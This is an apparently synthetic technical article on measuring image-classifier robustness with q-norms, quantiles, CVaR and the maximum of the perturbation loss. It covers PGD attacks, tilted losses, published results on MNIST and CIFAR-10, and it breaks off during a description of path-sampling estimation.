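# Scoring classifiers by q-norms, quantiles and CVaR of the loss under input perturbations

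## The loss around one input and the ways to summarize it

A classifier assigns an input, such as an image, one label from a fixed list. Most image classifiers today are neural networks that use the pixel values to compute a probability for each label and output the most probable one. Such a network can be right on nearly every ordinary photograph and still switch its answer after changes to the pixels that no person would notice. How well a classifier copes with such changes is usually called its robustness. Researchers have mostly measured it either by adding random noise to the input and averaging the results, or by searching for the most damaging change they can find. The two measurements often differ widely, so several groups have proposed scores in between, using the q-norm, a quantile, or the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance.

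All of these scores summarize the same thing, which is the classifier's loss across the many slightly changed versions of a single input.

### The perturbation loss

A loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for the right label and 1 for a wrong one. Cross-entropy loss also depends on confidence. It equals $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the right label. The loss is about 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9, 0.5 when $p$ is 0.6, 2 when $p$ is 0.14, and 8 when $p$ is 1/3000, and it has no upper limit. Researchers train on cross-entropy because it has a usable gradient, but they usually report accuracy, which is one minus the average 0-1 loss.

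Nobody labels the changed images by hand, so each one is given the label of the original image. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, point out that people ask two questions about a changed input: whether the prediction changed, and whether it is wrong. A network that gives the same wrong label everywhere around an input never changes its prediction but is always wrong. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, measure whether the prediction changes, while scores based on a loss against the true label measure whether it is wrong.

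In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues define a set of permitted perturbations for each input. For images, they mostly let every pixel value move up or down by at most a small $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, $\epsilon$ is 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

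The worst-case loss around an input depends only on the set of allowed perturbed inputs, but the average loss also depends on a probability distribution over that set. This is the perturbation distribution, and the inputs it can produce are the neighborhood of the original input. *It begins with a boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2023) treats the uniform distribution over a ball around the input as the prototypical example. Han and colleagues use Gaussian noise, which is unbounded.

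Now fix an input $x$ with label $y$, and draw a change $\delta$ from the perturbation distribution $\mu$. The loss of the classifier $h$ on the changed input,

$$L = \ell(h(x+\delta),\,y),$$

is a random number, because $\delta$ is random. It is the perturbation loss.

### Searching for the largest loss

A neighborhood in thousands of dimensions is far too large to check point by point, so in practice the largest loss comes from a search. The usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD). It begins at a random point of the neighborhood and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Then it moves every pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit, and repeats:

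$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x \ell(h(x^t),y))\big),$$

where $\mathcal S$ is the set of permitted changes and $\Pi$ is the pulling back. (The "descent" in the name is descent on the negative of the loss.)

The adversarial loss found by PGD is a lower bound on the true maximum, and it depends on how many steps and restarts the tester uses. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no other method using only gradients would find much higher losses, though they granted that isolated, much higher peaks could exist. However, when they attacked an MNIST network that had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on perturbations found by an attack, its accuracy was 93.2% against 40 steps from a single start and 89.3%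 against 100 steps with 20 restarts.

### Why the mean and the maximum disagree

The average and worst-case loss around an input can differ greatly. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, tested a CIFAR-10 network with standard training and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.03. The mean loss under uniform noise was 0.453, while the loss under PGD was 18.142, about forty times as high. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar gap in accuracy for an undefended CIFAR-10 network, which scored 94.38% on clean images, 91.31% on randomly perturbed ones and 1.25% under PGD.

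A toy case shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier adds up the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image and chooses between two labels by whether the sum exceeds a threshold. An attacker who moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction shifts the sum by $3072\epsilon$. Uniform noise within the same limits raises some values and lowers others, so most of it cancels, and the shift in the sum has a standard deviation of only $32\epsilon$. If a shift of $320\epsilon$ flips the label, the attacker needs about a tenth of the permitted change. For noise, a shift that large is ten standard deviations, which happens less than once in $10^{20}$ draws. No feasible amount of random testing would find the problem, and the mean loss would not reveal it.

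*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows that, for linear classifiers in general, robustness to random noise exceeds robustness to adversarial changes by a factor proportional to $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. A theorem in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) covers a setting where the probability that noise moves an input across the decision boundary falls exponentially with $d$, even when the noise is much larger than the attack. Real networks may not meet the assumptions of either result, but the CIFAR-10 figures show the same pattern.

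A small region of high loss can barely change the mean, but a region of almost no volume can determine the maximum completely. Han and colleagues illustrate the problem with the maximum using two inputs. The classifier is right on 99% of the neighborhood around point A and on 1% of the neighborhood around point B. A worst-case test labels both points not robust, although ordinary noise would nearly always cause a misclassification at B and seldom at A. Rice and colleagues observe that the maximum is not useful at all with Gaussian noise, because the worst perturbation can lie arbitrarily far from the input.

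Wang and colleagues compare two networks that read medical scans. The first reads 80% of scans correctly under any permitted change, but random scanner noise often fools it on the other 20%. The second is right on 95% of random perturbations overall but withstands every permitted change on far fewer scans. They argue that the second is better for a hospital, which seems right if scanner noise is the danger. If someone chooses the perturbation on purpose, the small size of a failure region offers little protection, because a gradient search is designed to find such regions. As Mądry and colleagues stress, a small loss at the true worst case guarantees that no permitted attack succeeds, which no average can guarantee.

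### The maximum and the essential supremum

There is a technical wrinkle in the word "maximum". Imagine a neighborhood where the loss is 0.1 everywhere except at one single point, where it is 8. The maximum is 8. But a uniform draw hits that point with probability zero, so no score that depends only on the distribution of the perturbation loss can register it. What such scores can register is the essential supremum, the largest value once one ignores sets of probability zero. *Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures* (2024) gives it, for a random loss $Z$, as

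$$\operatorname{ess\,sup}(Z) = \sup\{z : \mathbb P(Z \ge z) > 0\}.$$

In the example it equals 0.1. It can never exceed the maximum, which is why Robey and colleagues describe it as a weaker adversary.

When the loss is continuous and the perturbation distribution covers the whole neighborhood, the essential supremum equals the adversarial loss. If the loss is 8 at some point, it is also near 8 in a small region around that point, and that region has positive probability. This argument fails for the 0-1 loss, which is discontinuous, and Rice and colleagues exclude it when they identify the upper end of their scale with the adversarial loss. For a network under cross-entropy, the distinction hardly matters in practice. Even a region with probability $10^{-20}$ counts in full towards the essential supremum, but random sampling will still miss it.

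### Five summaries of the same ten losses

Suppose a neighborhood contains just ten equally likely perturbations. The loss is 0.1 on seven of them and 0.5, 2 and 8 on the other three.

The mean, or average loss, is what a random perturbation costs on average:

$$\mathbb E[L] = \frac{7(0.1)+0.5+2+8}{10} = 1.12.$$

The q-norm score raises each loss to a power $q \ge 1$, averages, and takes the $q$-th root, so that large losses count for more as $q$ grows:

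$$\|L\|_q = \big(\mathbb E[L^q]\big)^{1/q}.$$

At $q=1$ the score is the mean. At $q=2$ the average of the squares is 6.832 and the score is 2.61. At $q=10$ almost all of the average comes from the loss of 8, and the score is very nearly $8 \times 0.1^{1/10} = 6.35$. As $q$ goes to infinity the score rises to the essential supremum, though on real networks $q$ may have to be very large before the score comes close.

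The quantile score is the smallest value that the loss exceeds on at most a share $\rho$ of perturbations:

$$Q_\rho(L) = \inf\{t : \mathbb P(L > t) \le \rho\}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the tail share, the fraction of perturbations to be ignored. With $\rho = 0.2$, the two worst perturbations drop out and the score is 0.5. Bungert and colleagues use this definition, and note that it is called value-at-risk in finance and that $\rho = 0$ gives the essential supremum. Robey and colleagues call it the $\rho$-essential supremum. Their formal definition is the same, but they also print a version with a strict inequality, $\mathbb P(L \le u) > 1-\rho$, which recurs in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). The two versions agree when the loss has a smooth, gap-free distribution. They differ on these ten losses because exactly 80% of them are at most 0.5 and the strict version requires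 more than 80%, so it would return 2.

CVaR is the mean loss over the worst share $\rho$ of perturbations, or equivalently the average of the quantile scores for all tail shares from 0 to $\rho$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho(L) = \frac{1}{\rho}\int_0^\rho Q_s(L)\,ds.$$

At $\rho = 0.2$, CVaR is the mean of 2 and 8, which is 5. (Robey and colleagues label the CVaR symbol with $1-\rho$ where this formula has $\rho$.) People often describe CVaR as the mean of all losses at or above the quantile. That is correct for continuous distributions, but here it would include the 0.5 in the average and give 3.5. The integral avoids this, as does an equivalent formula that minimizes over a threshold. At $\rho = 1$ CVaR is the plain mean, and as $\rho$ shrinks to zero it approaches the essential supremum.

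The maximum is the largest loss anywhere in the neighborhood:

$$\max_{\delta} \ell(h(x+\delta),y) = 8.$$

Each of the ten perturbations has positive probability, so the essential supremum is 8 as well.

If there are only two labels, a cross-entropy loss above about 0.69 means that the classifier gave the right label less than half the probability. The classifier is therefore wrong on the last two of the same ten perturbations, where the 0-1 loss is 1, and right on the other eight, where it is 0.

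| Score | Cross-entropy loss | 0-1 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.12 | 0.2 |
| q-norm, q = 2 | 2.61 | 0.45 |
| q-norm, q = 10 | 6.35 | 0.85 |
| Quantile, ρ = 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| CVaR, ρ = 0.2 | 5 | 1 |
| Maximum | 8 | 1 |

Under the 0-1 loss, each score depends only on $p$, the share of perturbations that the classifier gets wrong. The mean is $p$ and the q-norm is $p^{1/q}$. The quantile score is 1 if $p$ is greater than $\rho$ and 0 otherwise, while CVaR is $p/\rho$, capped at 1. In the last column, $p$ and $\rho$ are both 0.2, so the quantile score is 0 and CVaR is 1.

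With cross-entropy, the quantile score and CVaR also differ in how they respond to very large losses. If the loss of 8 rises to 800, the quantile score stays at 0.5, because it depends on how many losses lie above it and not on their size. CVaR rises from 5 to 401, and the mean from 1.12 to 80.32.

### From one input to a test set

Everything so far concerns one input, and a score for a classifier has to cover a whole test set. The published scores nearly all do this in the same way. They summarize the perturbation loss separately around each input and then take an ordinary mean over inputs:

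$$\text{score}(h) = \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\,S_{\delta\sim\mu}\big(\ell(h(x+\delta),y)\big)\Big],$$

where $S$ is any of the five summaries. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, write a family of training objectives in this form and call the inner part a perturbation risk function. Even the adversarial loss has an ordinary mean on the outside: it takes the worst perturbation of each image, then the average image.

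If the inner summary is also a mean, the formula becomes what Wang and colleagues named the statistically robust risk, an early formulation of the average end of the range. Robey and colleagues trace the practice of training on randomly perturbed data back to work by Holmström and Koistinen in 1992. Wang and colleagues added the idea of treating the average as a measure of robustness in its own right, for any loss and any perturbation distribution. Ordinary test loss is the special case where the perturbation is always zero.

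By the law of total expectation, averaging the loss over each input's perturbations and then over inputs gives the same result as averaging over both at once. None of the other summaries has this property. For example, if a test set contains the ten-perturbation input and a second input whose loss is 0.1 under every perturbation, the average loss is 0.61 whether we average within each input first or pool all twenty losses. The quantile score at $\rho = 0.2$ is 0.3 if we compute it for each input and average the results, 0.5 and 0.1. It is 0.1 if we pool the losses, because only three of the twenty exceed 0.1 and up to four may exceed the quantile at this $\rho$.

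The merging also reduces the number of perturbations needed to estimate the average. Wang and colleagues found that one random perturbation per input was often accurate enough, since the errors cancel across a large data set. Han and colleagues, who want a reliable figure for each input, needed around 10,000 perturbations per input on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. One perturbation per input is not enough for the other scores, because the q-norm, the quantile, CVaR and the maximum of a single loss all equal that loss, so their mean over inputs only estimates the average loss.

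## The q-norm of the loss: what it measures and how it ranks defenses

Rice and colleagues presented the q-norm score at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. At the time, most researchers treated robustness to random noise and robustness to attacks as separate subjects. Some critics said worst-case tests focus too much on the worst case, while others said random tests are too lenient. Rice and colleagues thought people very likely want something between the two, so they proposed a single scale that includes both tests.

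Intermediate values of $q$ are useful for Gaussian noise, for example, where the maximum is uninformative and the mean is of little help because random draws are seldom good attacks. Suppose the loss equals the distance, in standard deviations, that the noise moves an input either way along a fixed line. The q-norm is then 0.8 at $q=1$, 2.0 at $q=10$, 6.1 at $q=100$ and 19 at $q=1000$, while the maximum is infinite. Every finite $q$ gives a usable number, and a larger $q$ gives more weight to rare draws with high loss.

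Their proposition concerns the two ends of the scale. For a smooth loss, the score averaged over inputs is the expected loss on random perturbations at $q=1$ and the expected adversarial loss at $q=\infty$. The proof is short, since the q-norm is the mean at one end and the essential supremum at the other. Between the ends the score can only rise or stay level as $q$ grows. This follows from Jensen's inequality, since for $r>q$ the function $x^{r/q}$ is convex and so

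$$\big(\mathbb E[L^q]\big)^{r/q} \le \mathbb E[L^r].$$

### The exponent q and the p of a perturbation ball

Papers on robustness already contain another norm, and Rice and colleagues added a footnote to keep the two apart. The usual way to limit a perturbation $\delta$ is to limit its p-norm,

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^d |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel value $i$. This $p$ decides which perturbations belong to the neighborhood. The exponent $q$ comes in afterwards, when the tester combines the losses on those perturbations into one number.

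The p-norm of a perturbation also falls as $p$ grows, whereas the q-norm of the loss rises with $q$, because the p-norm uses a sum over pixel values and the q-norm uses an average over perturbations. For example, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03 gives a perturbation with a p-norm of 92 at $p=1$, 1.66 at $p=2$ and 0.03 at $p=\infty$.

Any $p$ can be combined with any $q$. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) tests classifiers on random corruptions from balls with different values of $p$, while staying at the average end of the $q$ scale. In their main experiments, Rice and colleagues instead kept $p=\infty$, which limits the change to each pixel separately, and varied $q$ from 1 to 1,000. They also scored networks on rotated, flipped and rescaled images, where the neighborhood has no $p$.

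### What a value of q means

Since $q$ is an exponent, it has no obvious everyday meaning, and later writers have complained that it is hard to choose. A simple bound helps. Suppose the loss is at least $c$ on a share $m$ of the perturbations. Those perturbations alone contribute at least $m\,c^q$ to the average of $L^q$, so

$$\|L\|_q \ge c\,m^{1/q}.$$

The factor $m^{1/q}$ equals one half when $q=\log_2(1/m)$, so once $q$ reaches that value, a region of high loss $c$ brings the score to at least $c/2$. The required $q$ is about 3.3 for a region that covers a tenth of the neighborhood, 20 for a millionth, and only 66 for a share of $10^{-20}$. Conversely, $q=10$ is enough for regions down to about one part in a thousand, $q=100$ for regions down to about $10^{-30}$, and $q=1000$ for regions down to about $10^{-301}$. The choice of one half is arbitrary, and guaranteeing 90% of $c$ requires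 a $q$ about 6.6 times as large.

A converse comes from Markov's inequality. The share of perturbations with a loss of $c$ or more is at most

$$\left(\frac{\|L\|_q}{c}\right)^q.$$

If an input has a score of 0.7 at $q=100$, then losses of 1.4 or more occur on at most a fraction $2^{-100}$ of its neighborhood. This is a strong guarantee against random noise, but it requires the exact score, because an estimate that is too low would give a false guarantee.

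Random noise would rarely land in regions with shares as small as those in these examples, but in thousands of dimensions a region can be wide and still fill a tiny share of the volume. Take the cube of permitted changes to a CIFAR-10 image and, inside it, a smaller cube with sides half as long. The smaller cube fills only $2^{-3072}$ of the larger one. If the loss were high there and low everywhere else, the bound would guarantee half of the high loss only for $q \geq 3072$. An attack that follows the gradient might still find that region easily, because the gradient can guide it along all 3,072 directions at once. The $q$-norm can therefore be far below the worst-case loss even when $q$ is large.

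### A worked case in 3,072 dimensions

A loss with a simple formula makes this easier to see. Let the loss be

$$L = e^{w\cdot\delta},$$

where $w\cdot\delta$ is a weighted sum of the changes to 3,072 pixel values. The noise is uniform between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ on each value, and all the weights are equal, with $w_i\epsilon = 0.001$. The case is an illustration and describes no actual network, but its shape is not arbitrary. When a two-label network is confident and correct, its cross-entropy loss is close to $e^{-z}$, where $z$ is the lead of the right label over the wrong one before the network converts its outputs to probabilities. If small perturbations change $z$ about linearly, the loss is roughly a constant times $e^{w\cdot\delta}$, and a constant factor multiplies the q-norm at every $q$ alike.

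The noise on each pixel is independent, so the average of $L^q$ is a product of 3,072 identical averages, one per pixel. Each is the mean of $e^{0.001qu}$ for $u$ uniform between $-1$ and $1$, which is $\sinh(0.001q)/(0.001q)$. Taking the logarithm and dividing by $q$ gives

$$\log\|L\|_q = \frac{3072}{q}\,\ln\frac{\sinh(0.001q)}{0.001q}.$$

The unperturbed loss is 1. The worst perturbation moves every pixel the full distance in the harmful direction, raising the log of the loss to 3.07.

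| q | Log of the score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 1.0005 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.64 |
| 10,000 | 2.15 | 8.60 |
| Maximum | 3.07 | 21.6 |

At $q=100$ the score is only 5% above the unperturbed loss, and it reaches half of the maximum only when $q$ is about 15,000. Under random noise, $w\cdot\delta$ has a standard deviation of 0.032. The worst perturbation is therefore 96 standard deviations from the mean, and even the score at $q=1000$ corresponds to a perturbation more than 15 standard deviations from it.

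Shrinking the neighborhood while keeping the maximum also makes a worst-case test milder. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends plotting the fraction of inputs that a model classifies correctly against the allowed perturbation size, instead of reporting it at a single size. In the worked case, the score at $q=1000$ equals the maximum in a neighborhood about a sixth as wide, and the score at $q=10{,}000$ equals the maximum in one about 70% as wide.

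This exchange rate depends on the classifier, however. Suppose a second classifier has the same kind of loss, but the loss depends on only 32 pixel values, each with $w_i\epsilon = 0.096$. Its maximum is again 21.6, and its mean is 1.05, against 1.0005 for the first. At $q=100$, it scores 8.4 while the first scores 1.05. An attacker has to control only 32 pixels to do damage, and noise is far more likely to push 32 pixels in a bad direction than 3,072. I think the best argument for using an intermediate $q$ is that it clearly separates these two classifiers when the mean and the maximum hardly do.

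### The tilted loss

A close relative of the q-norm replaces the power with an exponential. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, study the tilted loss

$$R_t(L) = \frac1t \log \mathbb E\big[e^{tL}\big],$$

where a positive $t$ gives extra weight to high losses. It tends to the mean as $t$ goes to 0 and to the maximum as $t$ goes to infinity, and *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020), an earlier paper on the same idea, proves that it rises with $t$ in between. Economists and decision theorists had a version long before. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) identifies the tilted loss over a whole population with the entropic risk that Howard and Matheson described in 1972.

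Li and colleagues average over training examples, so their $t$ sets how much the hardest examples count. Robey and colleagues use the same formula but average over perturbations of one input, so their version is a direct alternative to the q-norm. *Tilted Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2024) averages over random changes to the network's weights.

The connection to the q-norm takes one line. Moving the factor $1/t$ inside the logarithm gives

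$$R_t(L) = \log\Big(\mathbb E\big[(e^L)^t\big]\Big)^{1/t} = \log\big\|e^L\big\|_t,$$

so the tilted loss is the log of the t-norm of $e^L$. For cross-entropy, $e^L$ is $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability of the right label, and the tilted loss at $t=1$ is therefore the log of the average of $1/p$. The worked case above also serves for the tilted loss. If the loss were $w\cdot\delta$ itself, its tilted loss at $t=100$, 1,000 and 10,000 would be 0.05, 0.50 and 2.15.

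The tilted loss exponentiates each loss, so large losses affect it strongly at much lower parameter values than they do the q-norm. For the ten losses in the earlier example (seven of 0.1, and one each of 0.5, 2 and 8), the q-norm at $q=1$ is 1.12 and the tilted loss at $t=1$ is 5.70. If a region of share $m$ has loss $c$, the tilted loss is at least $c-\ln(1/m)/t$. The region's rarity therefore subtracts from $c$ in this bound, while in the corresponding bound for the q-norm it multiplies $c$ by a fraction. Doubling every loss doubles the q-norm but can change the tilted loss by much more than a factor of two.

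The exponential causes trouble in training. The gradient of the tilted loss is a weighted average of the gradients at each perturbation, with weights proportional to $e^{tL}$. At $t=10$, a perturbation with a loss of 8 gets about $10^{26}$ times the weight of one with a loss of 2. For the q-norm at $q=10$, the ratio is about 260,000. Robey and colleagues report that the gradient becomes unstable at large $t$ when they train deep networks. This is consistent with a proof by Li and colleagues that, for simpler models, the curvature of the tilted loss grows in proportion to $t$.

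### Rankings on MNIST and CIFAR-10

On each data set, Rice and colleagues scored a network with standard training, one trained with noise, and one trained adversarially with PGD (50 steps on MNIST, 10 on CIFAR-10). The noise was uniform, with a limit of 0.3 per pixel on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10. The scores below are path-sampling estimates, because plain random sampling gave values that were far too low at large $q$. The last column is the loss that PGD found.

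| Data set and training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| CIFAR-10, noise-trained | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |
| MNIST, standard | 0.043 | 0.160 | 1.420 | 4.456 | 11.649 |
| MNIST, noise-trained | 0.032 | 0.088 | 0.692 | 2.133 | 7.363 |
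| MNIST, adversarially trained | 0.039 | 0.048 | 0.101 | 0.187 | 0.270 |

On CIFAR-10 the noise-trained network has the lowest $q$-norm of the loss at $q=1$, with 0.405 against 0.453 for standard training and 0.733 for adversarial training. It is still best at $q=10$, but by $q=100$ the adversarially trained network is best, with 0.743 against 1.490 for the noise-trained network and 2.718 for the standard one. On MNIST the noise-trained network is also best at $q=1$, but the adversarially trained one is already best at $q=10$.

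On CIFAR-10 at $q=10$, the noise-trained network ranks first, the adversarially trained network second and the standard network third. Neither end of the scale gives that order, because the adversarially trained network ranks last on the mean and first under PGD. On MNIST, every order in the table also appears at one of the ends. Noise training beats standard training in every column on both data sets, so for that comparison the intermediate scores add only information about the size of the advantage.

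The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's score rises by only 9% between $q=1$ and $q=1000$, while the standard network's score rises elevenfold. A q-norm can stay that flat only if the loss around most inputs is almost constant under random noise, so most of the 0.733 is probably loss that the network would also have on clean images. If so, its poor rank at $q=1$ mainly reflects how well and how confidently it classifies clean images, rather than its sensitivity to noise.

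Even at $q=1000$, the q-norm is far below the worst-case loss. For the standard CIFAR-10 network it is 4.991, which is 28% of the loss under PGD. If a single input had exactly these two values, Markov's inequality would limit the share of perturbations with a loss at least as high as PGD's to about $10^{-560}$. A cube with sides 66% as long as the neighborhood's has about that share of its volume, so such a small share does not imply that these perturbations lie in a narrow region.

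Results on spatial transformations support this reading of $q$. Rice and colleagues flipped CIFAR-10 images, rotated them by up to 10 degrees, rescaled them by up to 10% and cropped them by up to 4 pixels each way, so each perturbation had five parameters instead of 3,072. With so few parameters, bad perturbations take up a much larger share of the neighborhood, so the score should approach the maximum at a smaller $q$, and it did. On the first 1,000 test images, the standard network scored 0.444, 2.450, 4.636 and 4.889 at the four values of $q$. The largest losses found averaged 5.625, and the score at $q=1000$ was 87% of that. A network trained on random transformations scored lower than the standard network throughout, at 0.186, 0.879, 1.615 and 1.711, with a largest loss of 2.021. The comparison included no adversarially trained network, so it doesn't show whether the order would change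 here too.

### Training on the q-norm

Rice and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST to minimize the q-norm at $q=10$, 100 and 1,000. For each training image, they estimated the q-norm either from 50 random draws or by path sampling with a similar amount of computation. They then scored the trained networks by path sampling, as before.

| Training objective | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD |
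|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws, q = 10 | 0.026 | 0.058 | 0.412 | 1.336 | 3.722 |
| Random draws, q = 100 | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.388 | 1.261 | 3.492 |
| Random draws, q = 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.390 | 1.268 | 3.488 |
| Path sampling, q = 10 | 0.031 | 0.075 | 0.467 | 1.307 | 5.012 |
| Path sampling, q = 100 | 0.028 | 0.058 | 0.304 | 0.816 | 2.613 |
| Path sampling, q = 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.045 | 0.239 | 0.684 | 1.646 |

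All six networks improve on the noise-trained network of the previous table in every column. Path sampling helps when the training objective has a large $q$. For training with $q=1000$, replacing random draws with path sampling cuts the score at $q=1000$ from 1.268 to 0.684 and the PGD loss from 3.488 to 1.646. For training with $q=10$, path sampling does worse than random draws in four of the five columns, including the $q=10$ column, where it scores 0.075 against 0.058.

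The two networks trained on random draws at $q=100$ and $q=1000$ are almost identical because both in effect trained on the worst of 50 random perturbations. With 50 draws, the estimated q-norm at $q=100$ is already at least 96% of the largest of the 50 losses.

The network trained at $q=1000$ with path sampling is the best of the six in every column, including the mean, which is harder to explain. The network trained at $q=10$ scores worst at $q=10$, where it should score best if each $q$ required a different compromise. Path sampling may have been a poor estimator at low $q$ with so few samples, or the harder objective may have helped the network generalize. Either way, these six networks do not show the trade-off between values of $q$ that appears in the comparison of standard, noise-trained and adversarially trained networks.

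Ordinary adversarial training also scores better than q-norm training when $q$ is large. The best q-norm network has lower scores than the adversarially trained one at $q=1$ (0.024 against 0.039) and, narrowly, at $q=10$ (0.045 against 0.048), but the adversarially trained network has lower scores at $q=100$ (0.101 against 0.239) and $q=1000$ (0.187 against 0.684). Training against PGD therefore gave a lower score at $q=1000$ than training on the estimated score itself. Rice and colleagues also tried q-norm training on CIFAR-10, where the number of samples needed made it difficult, and they left open how best to estimate the score during training.

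### How far the rankings can be trusted

The main comparison uses six networks, one for each combination of training method and data set, and both data sets consist of very small images. Repeating it with new networks would probably reproduce the large gaps at $q=100$ and above, but it might change the ranking on MNIST at $q=1$, where the three scores are 0.032, 0.039 and 0.043.

Results at the same $q$ are also hard to compare across data sets. The $q$ needed for a cube with half the neighborhood's width equals the number of pixel values in the image, which is 784 for MNIST, 3,072 for CIFAR-10, and 150,528 for a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in larger data sets. For images of that size, a score at $q=1000$ might lie quite close to the mean.

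A more serious problem is that cross-entropy depends on how confident a network is as well as on whether it is right. Dividing a network's logits, its raw outputs before they become probabilities, by a constant called the temperature changes its confidence. Doing this after training changes no predicted label but can reverse a q-norm ranking. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) finds that a high temperature during training, by contrast, can change accuracy under attack by 4 to 14 percentage points.

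Suppose a two-label network's logit for the right label is 5 higher than for the wrong one on nearly all perturbations of an input, but 18 lower on the remaining fraction of $10^{-20}$. Its losses are 0.007 and 18. Dividing the logits by 10 changes the losses to 0.47 and 1.95. At $q=10$ the original network has the better q-norm, 0.18 against 0.47, but at $q=100$ it has a much worse one, 11.4 against 1.23. The two networks predict the same label on every perturbation, yet their ranking reverses between $q=10$ and $q=100$, as does that of the noise-trained and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10.

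Confidence cannot fully explain the published rankings, since other experiments show that adversarially trained networks classify far more attacked images correctly. But it could shift the value of $q$ at which the order changes, and we cannot tell by how much from the losses alone. Reporting accuracy next to each score would help, as would choosing the best temperature for each network before scoring it. Using the 0-1 loss would remove the problem, but the proposition about the upper end would no longer apply, because it needs a smooth loss.

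The PGD column gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as attacks usually do. Rice and colleagues used 50 steps and 10 restarts on CIFAR-10 and 100 steps on MNIST, and a stronger attack might find higher losses. That would widen the gap between $q=1000$ and the worst-case estimate, but the scores at finite $q$ would not change because they do not depend on the attack.

No later study appears to have reported q-norm scores for other classifiers, and the proposal is now mainly a point of reference. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* still lists the q-norm and the tilted loss in 2025 as the existing objectives between the average and the worst case. In *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022) prove that, for a broad family of such losses, choosing the classifier with the lowest training loss will, with enough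 data, come close to the best classifier available. Their theorem assumes that the set of candidate classifiers is not too rich and that the loss changes at a bounded rate with the share $p$ of perturbations that the classifier gets wrong. It does not apply directly to the q-norm of the 0-1 loss, which is $p^{1/q}$ and has infinite slope at $p=0$ for any $q$ above 1.

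## Estimating the q-norm by path sampling

A q-norm averages over every perturbation in a neighborhood, so nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network. Rice and colleagues estimated it both with plain random draws and with path sampling, which moves in stages from random perturbations to damaging ones. The scores compared above come from path sampling. On CIFAR-10, the choice of estimator changes which network ranks first.

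### Why random draws fall short

The Monte Carlo estimate draws $m$ perturbations independently from the perturbation distribution, computes their losses $L_1,\dots,L_m$, and puts the sample average in place of the true one:

$$\hat Z_{\text{MC}} = \Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m L_i^q\Big)^{1/q}.$$

Let $M$ be the largest of the sampled losses. The sum is at least $M^q$ and at most $mM^q$, so

$$m^{-1/q}M \;\le\; \hat Z_{\text{MC}} \;\le\; M.$$

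For 500 draws, the factor $m^{-1/q}$ is 0.54 at $q=10$, 0.94 at $q=100$ and 0.994 at $q=1000$. At $q=1000$ the estimate is therefore within 1% of the largest loss in the sample, so computing it is in effect the same as running an attack that makes 500 random guesses.

The worked case from the previous section shows how weak such an attack is. Its loss is $e^{w\cdot\delta}$ over 3,072 pixel values, and $w\cdot\delta$ has a standard deviation of 0.032 under the noise. The best of 500 draws is typically about three standard deviations out, where the loss is 1.10. The true score at $q=1000$ is 1.64, and a single draw has a chance below $10^{-50}$ of reaching a loss that high. The perturbations that contribute most to the average of $L^{1000}$ are even farther out, at about 30 standard deviations. Taking 5,000 draws instead of 500 would therefore barely change the estimate.

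The error is nearly always in this direction. The sample average of $L^q$ is an unbiased estimate of $\mathbb E[L^q]$, but the $q$-th root is a concave function, so by Jensen's inequality the expected value of $\hat Z_{\text{MC}}$ is at most the true score. Markov's inequality also limits how often the estimate can be too high. For any factor $a>1$,

$$\mathbb P\big(\hat Z_{\text{MC}} \ge a\,\|L\|_q\big) \le a^{-q}.$$

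At $q=100$, the chance of overshooting by 10% is below one in 10,000. Nothing similar limits how far the estimate can fall short.

### From noise to damage in small steps

Path sampling replaces the single distribution $\mu$ with a family of distributions indexed by a number $t$ between 0 and $q$:

$$p(\delta\mid t) = \frac{L(\delta)^t\,\mu(\delta)}{z(t)}, \qquad z(t) = \int L(\delta)^t\,\mu(\delta)\,d\delta .$$

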